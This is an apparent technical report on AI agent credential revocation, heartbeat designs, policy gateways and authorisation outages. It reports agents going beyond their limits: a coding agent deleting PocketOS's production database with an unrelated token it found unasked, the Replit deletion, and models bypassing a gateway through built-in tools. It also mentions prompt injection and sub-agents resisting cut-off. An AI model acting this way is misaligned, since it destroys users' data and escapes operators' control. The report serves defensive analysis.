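These rules don't specify how a server should detect that the issuer has withdrawn a token early. They are also optional, and servers that run on the same machine as the agent normally take their credentials from the local environment instead. According to the protocol's security requirements (Model Context Protocol, 2026), tying a token to one server works only if the authorisation server supports it.

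The current revision (July 2026) made expiry easier to enforce. Clients used to keep long connections open, and servers had no clear way to report that a token had expired partway through, according to a guide from the login-software company Descope (2025, since updated). The revision removed those connections, so servers now answer each request separately.

The protocol uses bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it without a private key. In its August post, NIST recommends adding proof of possession.

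### Three ways to end access

The simplest way to end an agent's access is to let its token expire. The service needs only a clock and the issuer's public key, and the revocation lag is the time left on the token. Shorter tokens reduce the lag, but agents' tasks can run for many hours, so clients need refresh tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July revision explains how to request them. The issuer can then cut off an agent by refusing the next renewal, and the lag is at most the lifetime of one access token.

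During a long task, an agent may also accumulate every permission it has needed since it started. When a client asks for a broader token, the protocol calls for it to request its earlier permissions again along with the new ones.

A service can instead ask the issuer on every request whether the token is still valid. Revocation then takes effect almost immediately, unless the service caches the answers, but each tool call needs an extra network trip. Deochake says that such checks fail open when the issuer is unreachable, but operators can make them fail closed, as He and Yu do.

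The issuer can also push a revocation notice to every service that might accept the token. Each service that receives the notice can stop accepting the token within seconds. A service that misses it will keep accepting the token, because it can't detect that a notice was lost.

| Method | Longest access after withdrawal of a one-hour token | If the service can't reach the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for expiry | One hour | No change |
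| Ask at every request | Near zero, plus the life of any stored answer | The service refuses all requests or accepts up to an hour's lag |
| Push a notice | Delivery time | Up to an hour |

### Requiring a recent heartbeat

In Deochake's design, published in May 2026, a parent agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat, and its sub-agents can't use any tool without a recent one. If the heartbeats stop, the sub-agents lose access without anyone having to push a notice.

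1. The parent derives a key for each sub-agent and issues a credential containing a hash that ties the sub-agent to the parent's heartbeat key.
2. At fixed intervals, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current time slot and sends it to its sub-agents.
3. When a sub-agent calls a tool, the gate sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this number together with its latest heartbeat.
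4. The gate checks the heartbeat's age, the parent's signature on it, the tie between the credential and that parent, and the sub-agent's own signature.

The gate needs only its clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can do all this without a network connection. The operator can cut off every sub-agent by stopping the parent.

The revocation lag depends on three settings:

- Δh is the interval between heartbeats.
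- W_max is the greatest heartbeat age the gate is set to accept.
- ε is the largest possible difference between the parent's clock and the gate's.

Deochake defines the "zombie window", W_z, as the longest time that any sub-agent can still authenticate after the parent stops at time t_r.

The parent numbers its heartbeats by dividing time into slots of length Δh, so the last one has the number e_r = ⌊t_r/Δh⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the gate's clock shows t_v, the gate accepts that heartbeat as long as

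⌊t_v/Δh⌋ − e_r ≤ W_max/Δh

If W_max is a whole number of intervals, this is the same as

t_v < e_r·Δh + W_max + Δh

The last slot began no later than t_r, so e_r·Δh is at most t_r. The gate's clock may also be slow by up to ε, which lets the sub-agent continue for that much longer. Together these give the bound:

W_z ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

The extra Δh appears because the gate measures a heartbeat's age in whole slots. A heartbeat from slot 0 still counts as three slots old at the end of slot 3, when almost four intervals have passed.

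With Deochake's recommended settings of Δh = 10 seconds and W_max = 30 seconds, and a clock error of one second, the bound is 41 seconds. If the parent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and the operator stops the parent immediately afterwards, its sub-agents lose access by 12:00:41. If the sub-agents had instead received one-hour tokens at noon, and no service rechecked those tokens, they could continue until 13:00:00.

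Deochake calls this a 90-fold improvement, comparing the worst cases of 3,600 and 40 seconds and leaving out the clock error. If the operator stops the parent at a random moment, the average lag is about 35 seconds with heartbeats and 30 minutes with the token, a ratio of about 50. Against a credential that lasts five minutes, the worst-case ratio is about seven.

The bound also covers only the time after the operator acts. Deochake writes total exposure as t_d + W_z, where t_d is the time it takes to notice the problem and W_z is the time the bound limits. If noticing takes 20 minutes, heartbeats reduce the worst-case total from 80 minutes to just under 21.

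### Gaps in the printed algorithm

The age check in the paper's printed algorithm rejects heartbeats that are too old but not ones from the future, whose age comes out negative. This is dangerous because the signal for sub-agents to shut down is a special heartbeat with the highest possible slot number. A sub-agent that ignored the signal could present that heartbeat and pass the age check indefinitely. Deochake's own software rejected future heartbeats in his tests, and anyone who builds a gate from the paper should add the one comparison needed to do the same.

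The algorithm also checks only one parent. If a root agent controls coordinators that control workers, stopping the root cuts off the coordinators, but the coordinators could still sign heartbeats for their workers. The gate therefore has to check a heartbeat from every level. The paper's estimate that the work grows with the depth of the hierarchy accounts for this.

For services that use OAuth, Deochake suggests tokens that last 24 hours, since the heartbeats now limit access. A service without the heartbeat check would accept such a token for the full 24 hours, making it much less secure than the one-hour token it replaced.

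The design can't stop someone who steals the parent's heartbeat key, because the thief can sign new heartbeats. The operator would then have to send every gate a message over the network. Deochake would keep the key in protected hardware to make theft harder.

### Timing the cut-off

Deochake tested the design on one Apple workstation, with a Python version and a faster Rust version. With the recommended settings, sub-agents lost access after at most 39.2 seconds, within the 40-second limit the formula gives without clock error. With two-second heartbeats, they lost it after 7.8 seconds, against a limit of 8. In a test with three levels of agents, the lowest agent kept access for 8.16 seconds, over its stated limit of 8. Deochake counts this as a pass without explaining the difference.

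He then ran five GPT-4o-mini worker agents that reviewed code and queried databases in a sandbox. After he killed their parent, workers with one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens remained valid for most of an hour. Workers that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards.

This run used a limit of 20 seconds, with faster settings than he recommends. At roughly four calls a second, the recommended settings would have allowed up to 160 calls, almost as many as the tokens allowed in the time he measured. The advantage over tokens grows with time, since workers with tokens could have made about 14,000 calls in a full hour. Either method is too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database with its first call.

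### Wrongful denials and grace periods

A gate can't distinguish a stopped parent from a lost heartbeat, so it refuses access in both cases. Deochake simulated 100 legitimate sub-agents over 100 heartbeats, using the recommended settings, and dropped some heartbeats at random.

| Heartbeats lost | Legitimate attempts denied |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.39% |
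| 30% | 1.24% |

The rates are low because a sub-agent has to miss four heartbeats in a row before its last one is too old. At 10% loss, the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, well below the 0.15% in the table. Most of the other denials probably happened at the start, when a sub-agent that missed its first heartbeat had none to show. With 100 sub-agents and 10% loss, about 11 of 10,000 attempts (0.11%) would fail this way. If so, the parent could prevent most wrongful denials by sending the first heartbeat with the credential.

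The simulation is optimistic about real networks, where a single fault can block every heartbeat for a minute. After about 40 seconds all the sub-agents would stop, including the honest ones, and Deochake calls that unacceptable for mission-critical work. He proposes an optional grace period of g extra intervals:

W_z ≤ W_max + Δh + ε + g·Δh

With g = 3, the limit in the earlier example rises from 41 seconds to 71. He doesn't report denial rates for grace periods, but he did vary W_max, and a grace period has the same effect as a larger W_max. At 10% loss, raising W_max from 10 to 30 seconds reduced wrongful denials from 1.11% to 0.15%. The same change raised the limit on the lag from 21 seconds to 41, again allowing one second of clock error.

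The parent can also sign some heartbeats in advance. With three in reserve, wrongful denials at 10% loss fell to 0.01%. Deochake says in his discussion that this doesn't weaken safety, because the operator can replace the parent's heartbeat key. But the new key has to reach the gates over the network. If it doesn't, sub-agents can use up the reserve after the parent stops, and the limit is again 71 seconds. Sending each heartbeat by two independent routes also cut wrongful denials to 0.01%, with no extra lag, so it looks like the better choice for a company that has two routes.

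### How agents get past a working gateway

Cutting off a credential quickly doesn't help if the agent's calls never reach the gate that checks it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine and approves or denies agents' tool calls. When a user writes to the agent, the user's software signs the message along with a timestamp and a single-use random number. The gateway accepts the message if the timestamp is within five minutes of its own clock. The agent can then act for that user for a limited period, under rules it can't read or change.

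Kodathala tested eight attack scenarios on 15 models. The models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models attempted, which, as he notes, is expected when the policy denies the caller those tools. His account of how a company can lose this protection is more useful.

Agent software often comes with its own tools for running commands, changing files and browsing the web. In tests with two such products, Kodathala left these tools switched on alongside the gateway. The model used them to carry out the sensitive action without sending a request to the gateway, so the gateway could not refuse it.

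He offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A script can scan the agent's configuration and report an error if overlapping tools are on. The company can put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files. Or the gateway can keep all the passwords and insert them only into calls it has approved, so an agent that avoids the gateway has no password to use. The last remedy doesn't protect resources that don't need a password, such as local files, so it works best together with the restricted network.

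Protection can also fail when a company runs several copies of the gateway, called replicas, to share the load. They need to share one record of used random numbers. If each replica keeps its own, an attacker who has captured a signed message can send it again to a replica that has no record of it. With four replicas, the same message could pass four times before it expired, and each time it could renew the agent's permission to act for the user. Rate limits have the same weakness, because a limit of ten payments an hour becomes forty if each replica counts separately.

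Nothing looks wrong while this happens, because each replica correctly rejects any message it has already received. Engineers can find the problem by sending the same message to two replicas, but a test on a single machine would not reveal it.

### Changes after the credential is issued

An issuer withdraws a credential only when somebody knows of a reason to. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* describes an agent that has a certificate for writing code and running tests, and then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. In most systems the agent's certificate stays valid, but the paper's skills hash would detect the change.

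The hash covers the source code of open-source tools but only the public description (name, version and interface) of closed-source ones, so a supplier can change what a closed-source tool does without changing the hash. The gate also has to get the current list of tools from something the agent can't alter, or a compromised agent could present the old list.

Kodathala cites an email package called postmark-mcp, which had 15 clean releases before its developer added code that leaked users' emails. A hash of the source code would have revealed the change, but somebody would still have had to read the new code and notice the leak before approving it.

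An agent's instructions can change even more easily than its tools. The skills hash leaves out conversations, memories and users' instructions because they change all the time. If an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to email out the customer list, its certificate stays valid.

Heartbeats don't detect this either. In one test, Deochake told a worker to ignore authentication errors and keep calling tools. The gate denied all ten of its attempts, but only because he had already stopped the parent. While the parent is running, a misled sub-agent can authenticate normally. He suggests that a future version could include a hash of the agent's authorised context in each heartbeat. That might work for standing instructions, which rarely change, but it would be hard to apply to a conversation because the gate would have no expected hash to check against.

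### NIST's guidance

In its 2026 guidance, NIST mostly tells companies to use what they already know about managing identities to manage agents. In an August post, it criticises people for sharing their passwords with agents, and companies for running short-lived agents with long-lived credentials. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system operating it, and narrowly scoped tokens that work only at the intended service. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

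*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, an October post by Booth and three colleagues (2026), sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update, they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, which is a good reason to keep the rules on another machine, as Kodathala does.

"Temporary" could describe a one-hour token or a 41-second heartbeat limit, and Biometric Update's summary includes no target for revocation lag. NIST plans a practice guide with worked examples. The guide would be more useful if it gave the longest acceptable lag for different kinds of action, such as reading a document or making a payment.

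NIST also warns against asking people for approval too often, because they start clicking "allow" without reading. This is a problem for *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, which requires a person or organisation to authorise every change to an agent's tools. If the tools update daily, the requests will soon become routine. A company could approve minor updates automatically, but that rule might also have approved the release of postmark-mcp that leaked emails.

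## Outages caused by credential and policy checks

The faster a company wants to cut off a bad agent, the more often its checking systems need up-to-date confirmation from the credential issuer. More legitimate work then stops when the issuer or a checking system breaks down. The operators' reports on two such breakdowns, at Google Cloud in 2025 and in the Firefox browser in 2019, show how this happens. Neither involved an attacker or a revocation.

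### A blank field at Google Cloud

Google Cloud checks every request to its programming interfaces (APIs). Service Control, the program that does much of this checking, confirms that the caller is authorised and within its quota (the limit on how much it may use). According to Google's final incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the outage of 12 June 2025 was caused by code for extra quota checks that engineers had added two weeks earlier.

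Google had released the code region by region, which normally exposes a fault before it spreads, but no policy of the kind that triggered the faulty part was present during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update inserted a policy with blank fields, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. The new code tried to read a missing value and could not handle the error. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

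Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had switched off the new check everywhere using its built-in "red button". Smaller regions recovered first. In the large Iowa region, the restarting copies of Service Control all read the policy database at once and overloaded it, so recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

The main outage lasted three hours, according to Google (2025). The affected AI services included Speech-to-Text, the chatbot service Dialogflow and the Vertex Gemini API, which companies use to access Google's Gemini models. Vertex AI Online Prediction, which serves models to customers, recovered last. The status updates in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) show it back to normal at 6:18 p.m., about seven and a half hours after the trouble began. Virtual machines that had already started kept running.

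Google promised to rebuild Service Control so that it "fails open" and still serves requests if a check breaks. Failing open makes sense for quotas, because a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour only uses some extra capacity. It would be a bad rule for authorisation, because an outage could then expose one company's data to another. Google didn't specify in its report which checks this applies to.

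In a later outage, on 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that supports all Gemini models, and customers got errors for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). Google's remedies were stricter validation of changes and better alerts. Google did not promise to make the filter fail open, which would let the models answer unfiltered, and few people would want that.

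Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on the same afternoon as Google's in June 2025. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) attributes it to the failure of a storage system that relied partly on an unnamed outside cloud company. Every request to Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running models, failed for two hours and 28 minutes. Cloudflare's login service, Access, is designed to fail closed, so it refused every login that depended on a user's identity. Programs could still log in with service tokens or certificates.

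### An expired certificate in Firefox

Firefox loads an add-on, such as an ad blocker, only if Mozilla has signed it. Mozilla introduced this rule in 2015 because of serious problems with malicious add-ons. Each add-on has its own certificate, which links to Mozilla's root certificate through an intermediate certificate that nearly all add-ons share. The intermediate certificate expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019, according to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019). Firefox rechecks add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so the add-ons disappeared gradually over the following day. Mooney estimates in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* that 40 to 50% of users had at least one add-on.

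*Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) found that the team running Mozilla's signing service knew the intermediate certificate was about to expire but believed that Firefox ignored expiration dates. After an earlier outage, Mozilla had stopped Firefox from checking the dates on add-ons' individual certificates, but Firefox still checked the date on the intermediate one, and nobody had tested the browser with its clock set forward.

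Re-signing more than 15,000 add-ons would have taken too long, so Mozilla issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one. Existing signatures verified under the new certificate, so no add-on had to change. Mozilla delivered the certificate inside a special add-on signed using that certificate. About three hours earlier, it had also sent out a fix that suspended the daily recheck so that people who still had their add-ons would keep them, which in effect made Firefox fail open for those users.

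Mozilla sent out the new certificate in just under nine hours, and most users received it six to twelve hours later. Some of the delay came from keeping the root key offline, a sensible security measure that meant an engineer had to drive to where it was stored. The first few attempts produced the wrong certificate, and each took an hour or two to test. Mozilla had also switched off its signing service to avoid making things worse, which made it harder to sign and test the fix.

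Delivery was slow too. The fastest channel was a system for running experiments, which Firefox checked every six hours. It couldn't reach people who had opted out of experiments or data collection, or who used Firefox on Android. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) reports eight versions of the special add-on and six new browser releases in the weeks that followed. The last fix went out on 24 May.

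Saint-Andre and Miller ask whether it would have been enough for the certificate to be valid when Mozilla signed the add-on. Keyless model signing follows that rule. Firefox also required the certificate to be valid when it later checked the add-on, so when the certificate expired, Firefox disabled add-ons that nobody had altered.

The problem partly returned when a root certificate expired on 14 March 2025. This time Mozilla had prepared newer versions of the browser, and it warned developers in *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025) that add-ons would stop working only in old versions.

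### Browsers that accepted a missing answer

Web browsers could check whether a website's certificate had been revoked by querying the issuer's revocation service through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). For a long time, if no answer came, they failed open and connected to the site instead of refusing, a policy known as soft-fail.

Suppose a thief steals a bank's private key and the issuer revokes the certificate. To use the key, the thief has to intercept customers' connections to the bank, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi network in a café. When a customer's browser connects through that network, it receives the revoked certificate and queries the issuer to check its status. The thief blocks the query, so the browser times out and shows the thief's page as secure.

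In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, Google engineer Adam Langley compared soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because the check works almost all the time but fails during an attack. Issuers' answers stay valid for days, so a thief who can't block the query can instead save a "good" answer from before the revocation and present it with the certificate.

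Refusing every certificate whose revocation check went unanswered would have caused other problems. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks all outside traffic until the guest logs in on a secure page, so the browser couldn't have checked that page's certificate. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) adds that anyone who flooded an issuer's OCSP service with traffic could have taken down many of the websites that relied on it.

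Langley makes an exception for signed programs, which also applies to signed models. Someone who uploads a malicious model to a public hub usually has no control over the network of the company that downloads it. A soft-fail revocation check would stop that attacker unless they could also block the company's queries. It wouldn't stop an intruder already inside the company's network.

By 2026, browsers had largely moved from live queries to lists they store locally. Chrome stopped making most live queries in 2012 and instead receives a list of selected revocations. An attacker can defeat a list only by blocking every update from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one query during an attack. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) puts Chrome's coverage at about 1% of revocations, or 35,000 out of four million. Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all revocations, which takes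 about 300 kB a day and updates every 12 hours. In August 2025, Mozilla turned off live queries for the most common type of certificate.

Certificate issuers were also moving away from online revocation checks. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly because each query revealed which website somebody was visiting (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). The service had been handling about 340 billion queries a month. Let's Encrypt is also cutting the life of its certificates from 90 days to 45, which limits how long a stolen key is useful if nobody notices the revocation.

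These changes improved reliability more than they reduced the lag. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) examines a Let's Encrypt revocation list that software could keep using for nine days, and points out that attackers now need only minutes. A stored list looks more promising for a company's own agents, because even a company with 100,000 agents would have a short list of revoked credentials. It could send that list to its gates every minute, and each gate could refuse to use a list older than an agreed limit.

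### What one more service costs

Suppose a model server and the service that checks its users' credentials are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. If the gate fails closed, users need both:

availability = 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001, or about 99.8%

downtime = (1 − 0.998001) × 8,760 hours ≈ 17.5 hours a year

Without the check, downtime would be about 8.8 hours a year, so the check doubles it. Each further service that the check depends on adds downtime in the same way. Releasing a model's key to verified hardware, for example, can depend on five services. If each were available 99.9% of the time and the verifiers had no stored answers, no new server could start for about 44 hours a year.

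A fail-open gate would keep downtime at 8.8 hours a year but admit everyone unchecked for about as long. Accidental outages would cover only 0.1% of the year, so a thief with a revoked credential would be unlikely to encounter one, but that percentage would not reflect the risk from a thief who could cause an outage.

Running a second copy of the checking service helps a great deal if the copies fail independently. Two such copies, each available 99.9% of the time, would both be down for about 32 seconds a year. But Google had a copy of Service Control in every region, and one bad policy crashed them all. Google has promised to spread such data gradually in future, whatever the business need for speed. Gradual spreading is a problem for revocation notices, because a notice that takes an hour to spread gives a stolen credential an extra hour. A better compromise is to send the notices quickly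 in a simple, fixed format and have each gate reject any update it can't read and keep its previous list.

### Caching a verdict for an hour

Caching verdicts, as NVIDIA's software can do with revocation answers, hides short outages. Suppose a gate reuses each "valid" answer for an hour, and the checking service then goes down for ten minutes. Five out of six agents have an answer that lasts through the outage. The others lose access when their answers run out, on average halfway through. If agents work constantly and their answers expire at evenly spread times, the average loss in an outage of d minutes, for outages of up to an hour, is:

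average access lost = d² ÷ 120 minutes

For a ten-minute outage that is 50 seconds. The price is up to an hour of revocation lag.

The gate can instead query the service every minute rather than every hour, and reuse the last result only when the service is down, for up to an hour.

| Gate's rule | Access lost in a 10-minute outage | Access lost in a 3-hour outage | Longest revocation lag, service up | Longest revocation lag, service down |
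|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at every request | 10 minutes | 3 hours | Near zero | Near zero |
| Reuse each answer for an hour | 50 seconds on average | 2.5 hours on average | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Ask every minute, keep the last answer for up to an hour | None | About 2 hours | 1 minute | 1 hour |

The last rule seems clearly better than plain caching for any company that can handle the extra queries, but a thief who can block the checking service still gets the full hour.

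Caching does not help new agents or users, because the gate has no stored result for them. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how an oversized bot-detection file crashed much of Cloudflare's network software. People already logged in through Cloudflare Access kept their sessions, but most new logins failed. A company that starts new sub-agents every few minutes would lose much of its capacity in such an outage, even though its older agents kept working.

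### Grace periods, reduced function and overrides

A grace period lets a gate accept a credential for a fixed time after it expires. Unless it also triggers an alarm, it only postpones the outage. With a week's grace and prominent warnings, Mozilla would have learned on 4 May that Firefox did check the expiry date, and would have had seven days to fix the problem. A grace period should never apply to a revoked credential. The heartbeat design for sub-agents uses the same idea on a scale of seconds, to reduce wrongful denials when messages are lost.

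Another option is to keep running with reduced function. While the revocation service is down, a gate could let agents read documents but refuse payments and deletions. Somebody has to sort the actions by risk before an outage happens. In June 2025, Cloudflare's engineers did not begin reworking the rules that depended on users' identities until more than an hour after the outage started.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, published in May 2026, explains that the company's systems now use the last configuration known to work where they can. Otherwise, each system fails open or closed, as engineers decided in advance. For example, the bot detector lets traffic through if it breaks and has no older file to use. This is far more careful than applying one rule to everything, such as a single Kubernetes failure setting for every webhook.

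An emergency override lets an authorised person bypass the check, but it can break along with the check. In the June outage, the emergency control for disconnecting Cloudflare's WARP software, which links employees' devices to company networks, depended on the same failed storage and didn't work. Staff had a similar problem during a power failure at a Google data centre in Britain in October 2026. They tried to switch the building to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked the switch because it was reading a live voltage on a disconnected line.

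Overrides can also weaken security in ways that are easy to miss. During the outage, Cloudflare used a kill switch to stop its check for whether visitors are human from blocking people. While the switch was on, single-use tokens worked more than once, so an attacker could have reused an old one.

Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise its engineers for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. Before that, only a handful of people had emergency access. Wider access makes a quick repair more likely, but gives attackers more people to target. Emergency permissions should therefore expire within hours, and every use should alert someone other than the person who requested access.

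### When stopping is dangerous

The right choice when a check fails depends on what stopping would do. Let p be the chance that a credential the gate can't check is in fact bad, B the harm from running a system with a bad credential, and S the harm from stopping a good one. Refusing is better if:

p × B > (1 − p) × S

If one unverifiable credential in a thousand is bad, refusing them makes sense only when the harm from accepting a bad one is at least about a thousand times the harm from refusing a good one. An agent that transfers money can easily meet that test, because a stolen credential could empty an account, while a short delay usually does little harm. If an attacker can cause outages, an unverifiable credential is more likely to be bad, which strengthens the case for refusing.

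For software that watches patients for sepsis, S can be a death. If the hospital's Internet connection fails at 3 a.m., the software is almost certainly the same program that passed its check at midnight. Switching it off would remove a warning that nurses rely on, and they might not notice, because the software is also silent when every patient is stable. Similarly, the Google Cloud outage in June 2025 took down the monitoring systems that should have alerted some customers to it.

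Checks on such software should be strict at installation and at every version change, when a delay harms nobody who already depends on it. Once the software is running, a failed status check should alert the staff but leave the alarms on. The hospital could still suspend riskier functions, such as drafting orders for blood tests, until the check works again.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. An agent moving records between two databases may have deleted some of the old copies before finishing the new ones. In the Firefox outage, some users lost data that belonged to their disabled add-ons, and Mozilla couldn't find a fix that avoided this. A gate can reduce the danger by checking before a task begins and, if a later check gets no answer, allowing the agent a few minutes to reach a safe stopping point.

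The hospital should respond differently to a confirmed revocation. If the issuer has withdrawn the sepsis software's certificate because the software misses cases, nurses are relying on a faulty monitor for as long as it runs. The hospital should then switch it off, but only after telling the ward, so that somebody starts checking the patients by hand.

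## When an agent with valid credentials does damage

In the outages at Google and Mozilla, failed checks stopped legitimate work, but an agent can also pass every check and then do damage. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent used a valid credential to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms.

In a better-known case from July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. The PocketOS deletion is better documented because PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts that include the command.

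### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume (a virtual disk), though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

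The agent found a token for this in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production database and PocketOS's recent backups. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company eventually recovered all the data. Railway keeps its own disaster backups off site.

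When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, though this account fits the request the agent sent. The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks changes to code, but read literally, that rule didn't cover a request to a hosting company.

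Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything, but Railway's *Public API* lists three types: an account token for everything the user can reach, a workspace token for one workspace, and a project token for one environment, such as staging. Abdelwahab says Crane's was an account token, and concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane is correct that a token's type doesn't limit which operations it permits, but it does limit where the token works.

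Railway already let users undo such a deletion, but only if they made it on its website, which kept a deleted volume for 48 hours. The API command took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, in reply to another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

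### The deletion, check by check

| Check | Result on 24 April | What would have stopped the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Passed: Railway recognised the token as its own | Nothing at this step |
| Expiry | Passed: the token was long-lived | A token that expired soon after the domain work |
| Revocation | Passed: nobody had withdrawn the token | Deleting the token after the domain work |
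| Binding | Railway required only the token itself | A private key that the agent couldn't use |
| Attestation | Railway required none | A rule that only the domain-management program could use the token |
| Scope | Passed: the token covered the whole account | A token limited to staging or to domains |

Expiry would have prevented the deletion only because the token was an old one left in a file. Railway also issues access tokens that last one hour, and one of those would have expired before the agent used it. But if Crane had logged the agent in that afternoon with access to production, its token would still have been valid and the deletion would have gone through.

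Railway revokes a token as soon as the user deletes it, but nobody at PocketOS knew of a reason to delete this token until the volume was gone. Deleting the volume took nine seconds, so even the heartbeat design, with its 41-second limit, would have been too slow.

Binding the token to a private key would have worked if the key had been somewhere the agent couldn't use it, such as a separate machine. If the key had been in the same file as the token, the agent could have used both.

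The request would probably have passed attestation as well. It came from a customer's own machine, running a tool the customer had chosen, so accurate evidence about the machine would have given Railway no reason to refuse. Tying the token to one program would have blocked the request, but only by narrowing the token's permitted use, which is a form of scoping.

### Four questions the token left open

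A valid credential doesn't show whether an action serves the purpose of the person the agent works for, whether its parameters are right, whether the agent's assumptions about the world still hold, or what combined effect the action has with earlier ones.

Crane wanted a staging problem fixed and had created the token for domains, but neither purpose was part of the token. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes limiting an agent's authority to the task its user granted, with a monitor outside the model that checks each operation that moves data, such as an upload or an email. Limiting authority this way is harder when the task is badly worded. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, told agents to tidy a production database by removing everything except five named tables. The list left out the backup copy of the orders. On three of the nine database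 systems, agents destroyed protected records in that backup in more than 80% of trials. They were following their instructions, so a credential for "tidying the database" would have covered the deletion.

The parameters of Crane's request were well formed, but the volume ID belonged to production. Many tools for building agents leave it to the developer to catch this kind of error. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy, such as the account that will receive a payout. His ScopeGate compares that account with an approved list that the model can't change. A similar list of staging volumes could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS if every request had to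 go through the gate. These checks can't catch a wrong value that the policy allows. If the policy allows refunds up to $100, an agent can still refund $90 instead of $9.

An agent can do damage with a sensible command if it is wrong about its surroundings. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the Replit incident as an offline experiment. An agent had to fix a bug, and running the project's tests was a natural way to check the fix. In one version the tests used the production database, and running them wiped 1,206 records. The control version used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the production database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across their replications, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, but writing such a warning requires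 knowing about the hazard in advance.

Earlier actions matter because the agent's whole sequence was much more suspicious than any one step, and Railway's API received only the last. The agent had read a file, taken a token from it and then sent the deletion. Coding agents normally read a project's files, and an account's owner may delete volumes. Wang and colleagues also describe an email assistant that lost its user's instruction to only suggest deletions, then deleted more than 200 emails. Checking each deletion separately might have found nothing wrong.

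### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone leads into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory so it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the bills.

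The compiler had both its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would choose an output file by giving the compiler a capability for it, so a user without access to the billing file could not choose that file.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the condition for agents, where R is the set of permitted pairs:

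(agent, resource) ∈ R, but (user, resource) ∉ R

For example, an employee who can't open the salary database asks for salary data from an agent that can. If the agent uses its own permission to answer, the employee sees the data.

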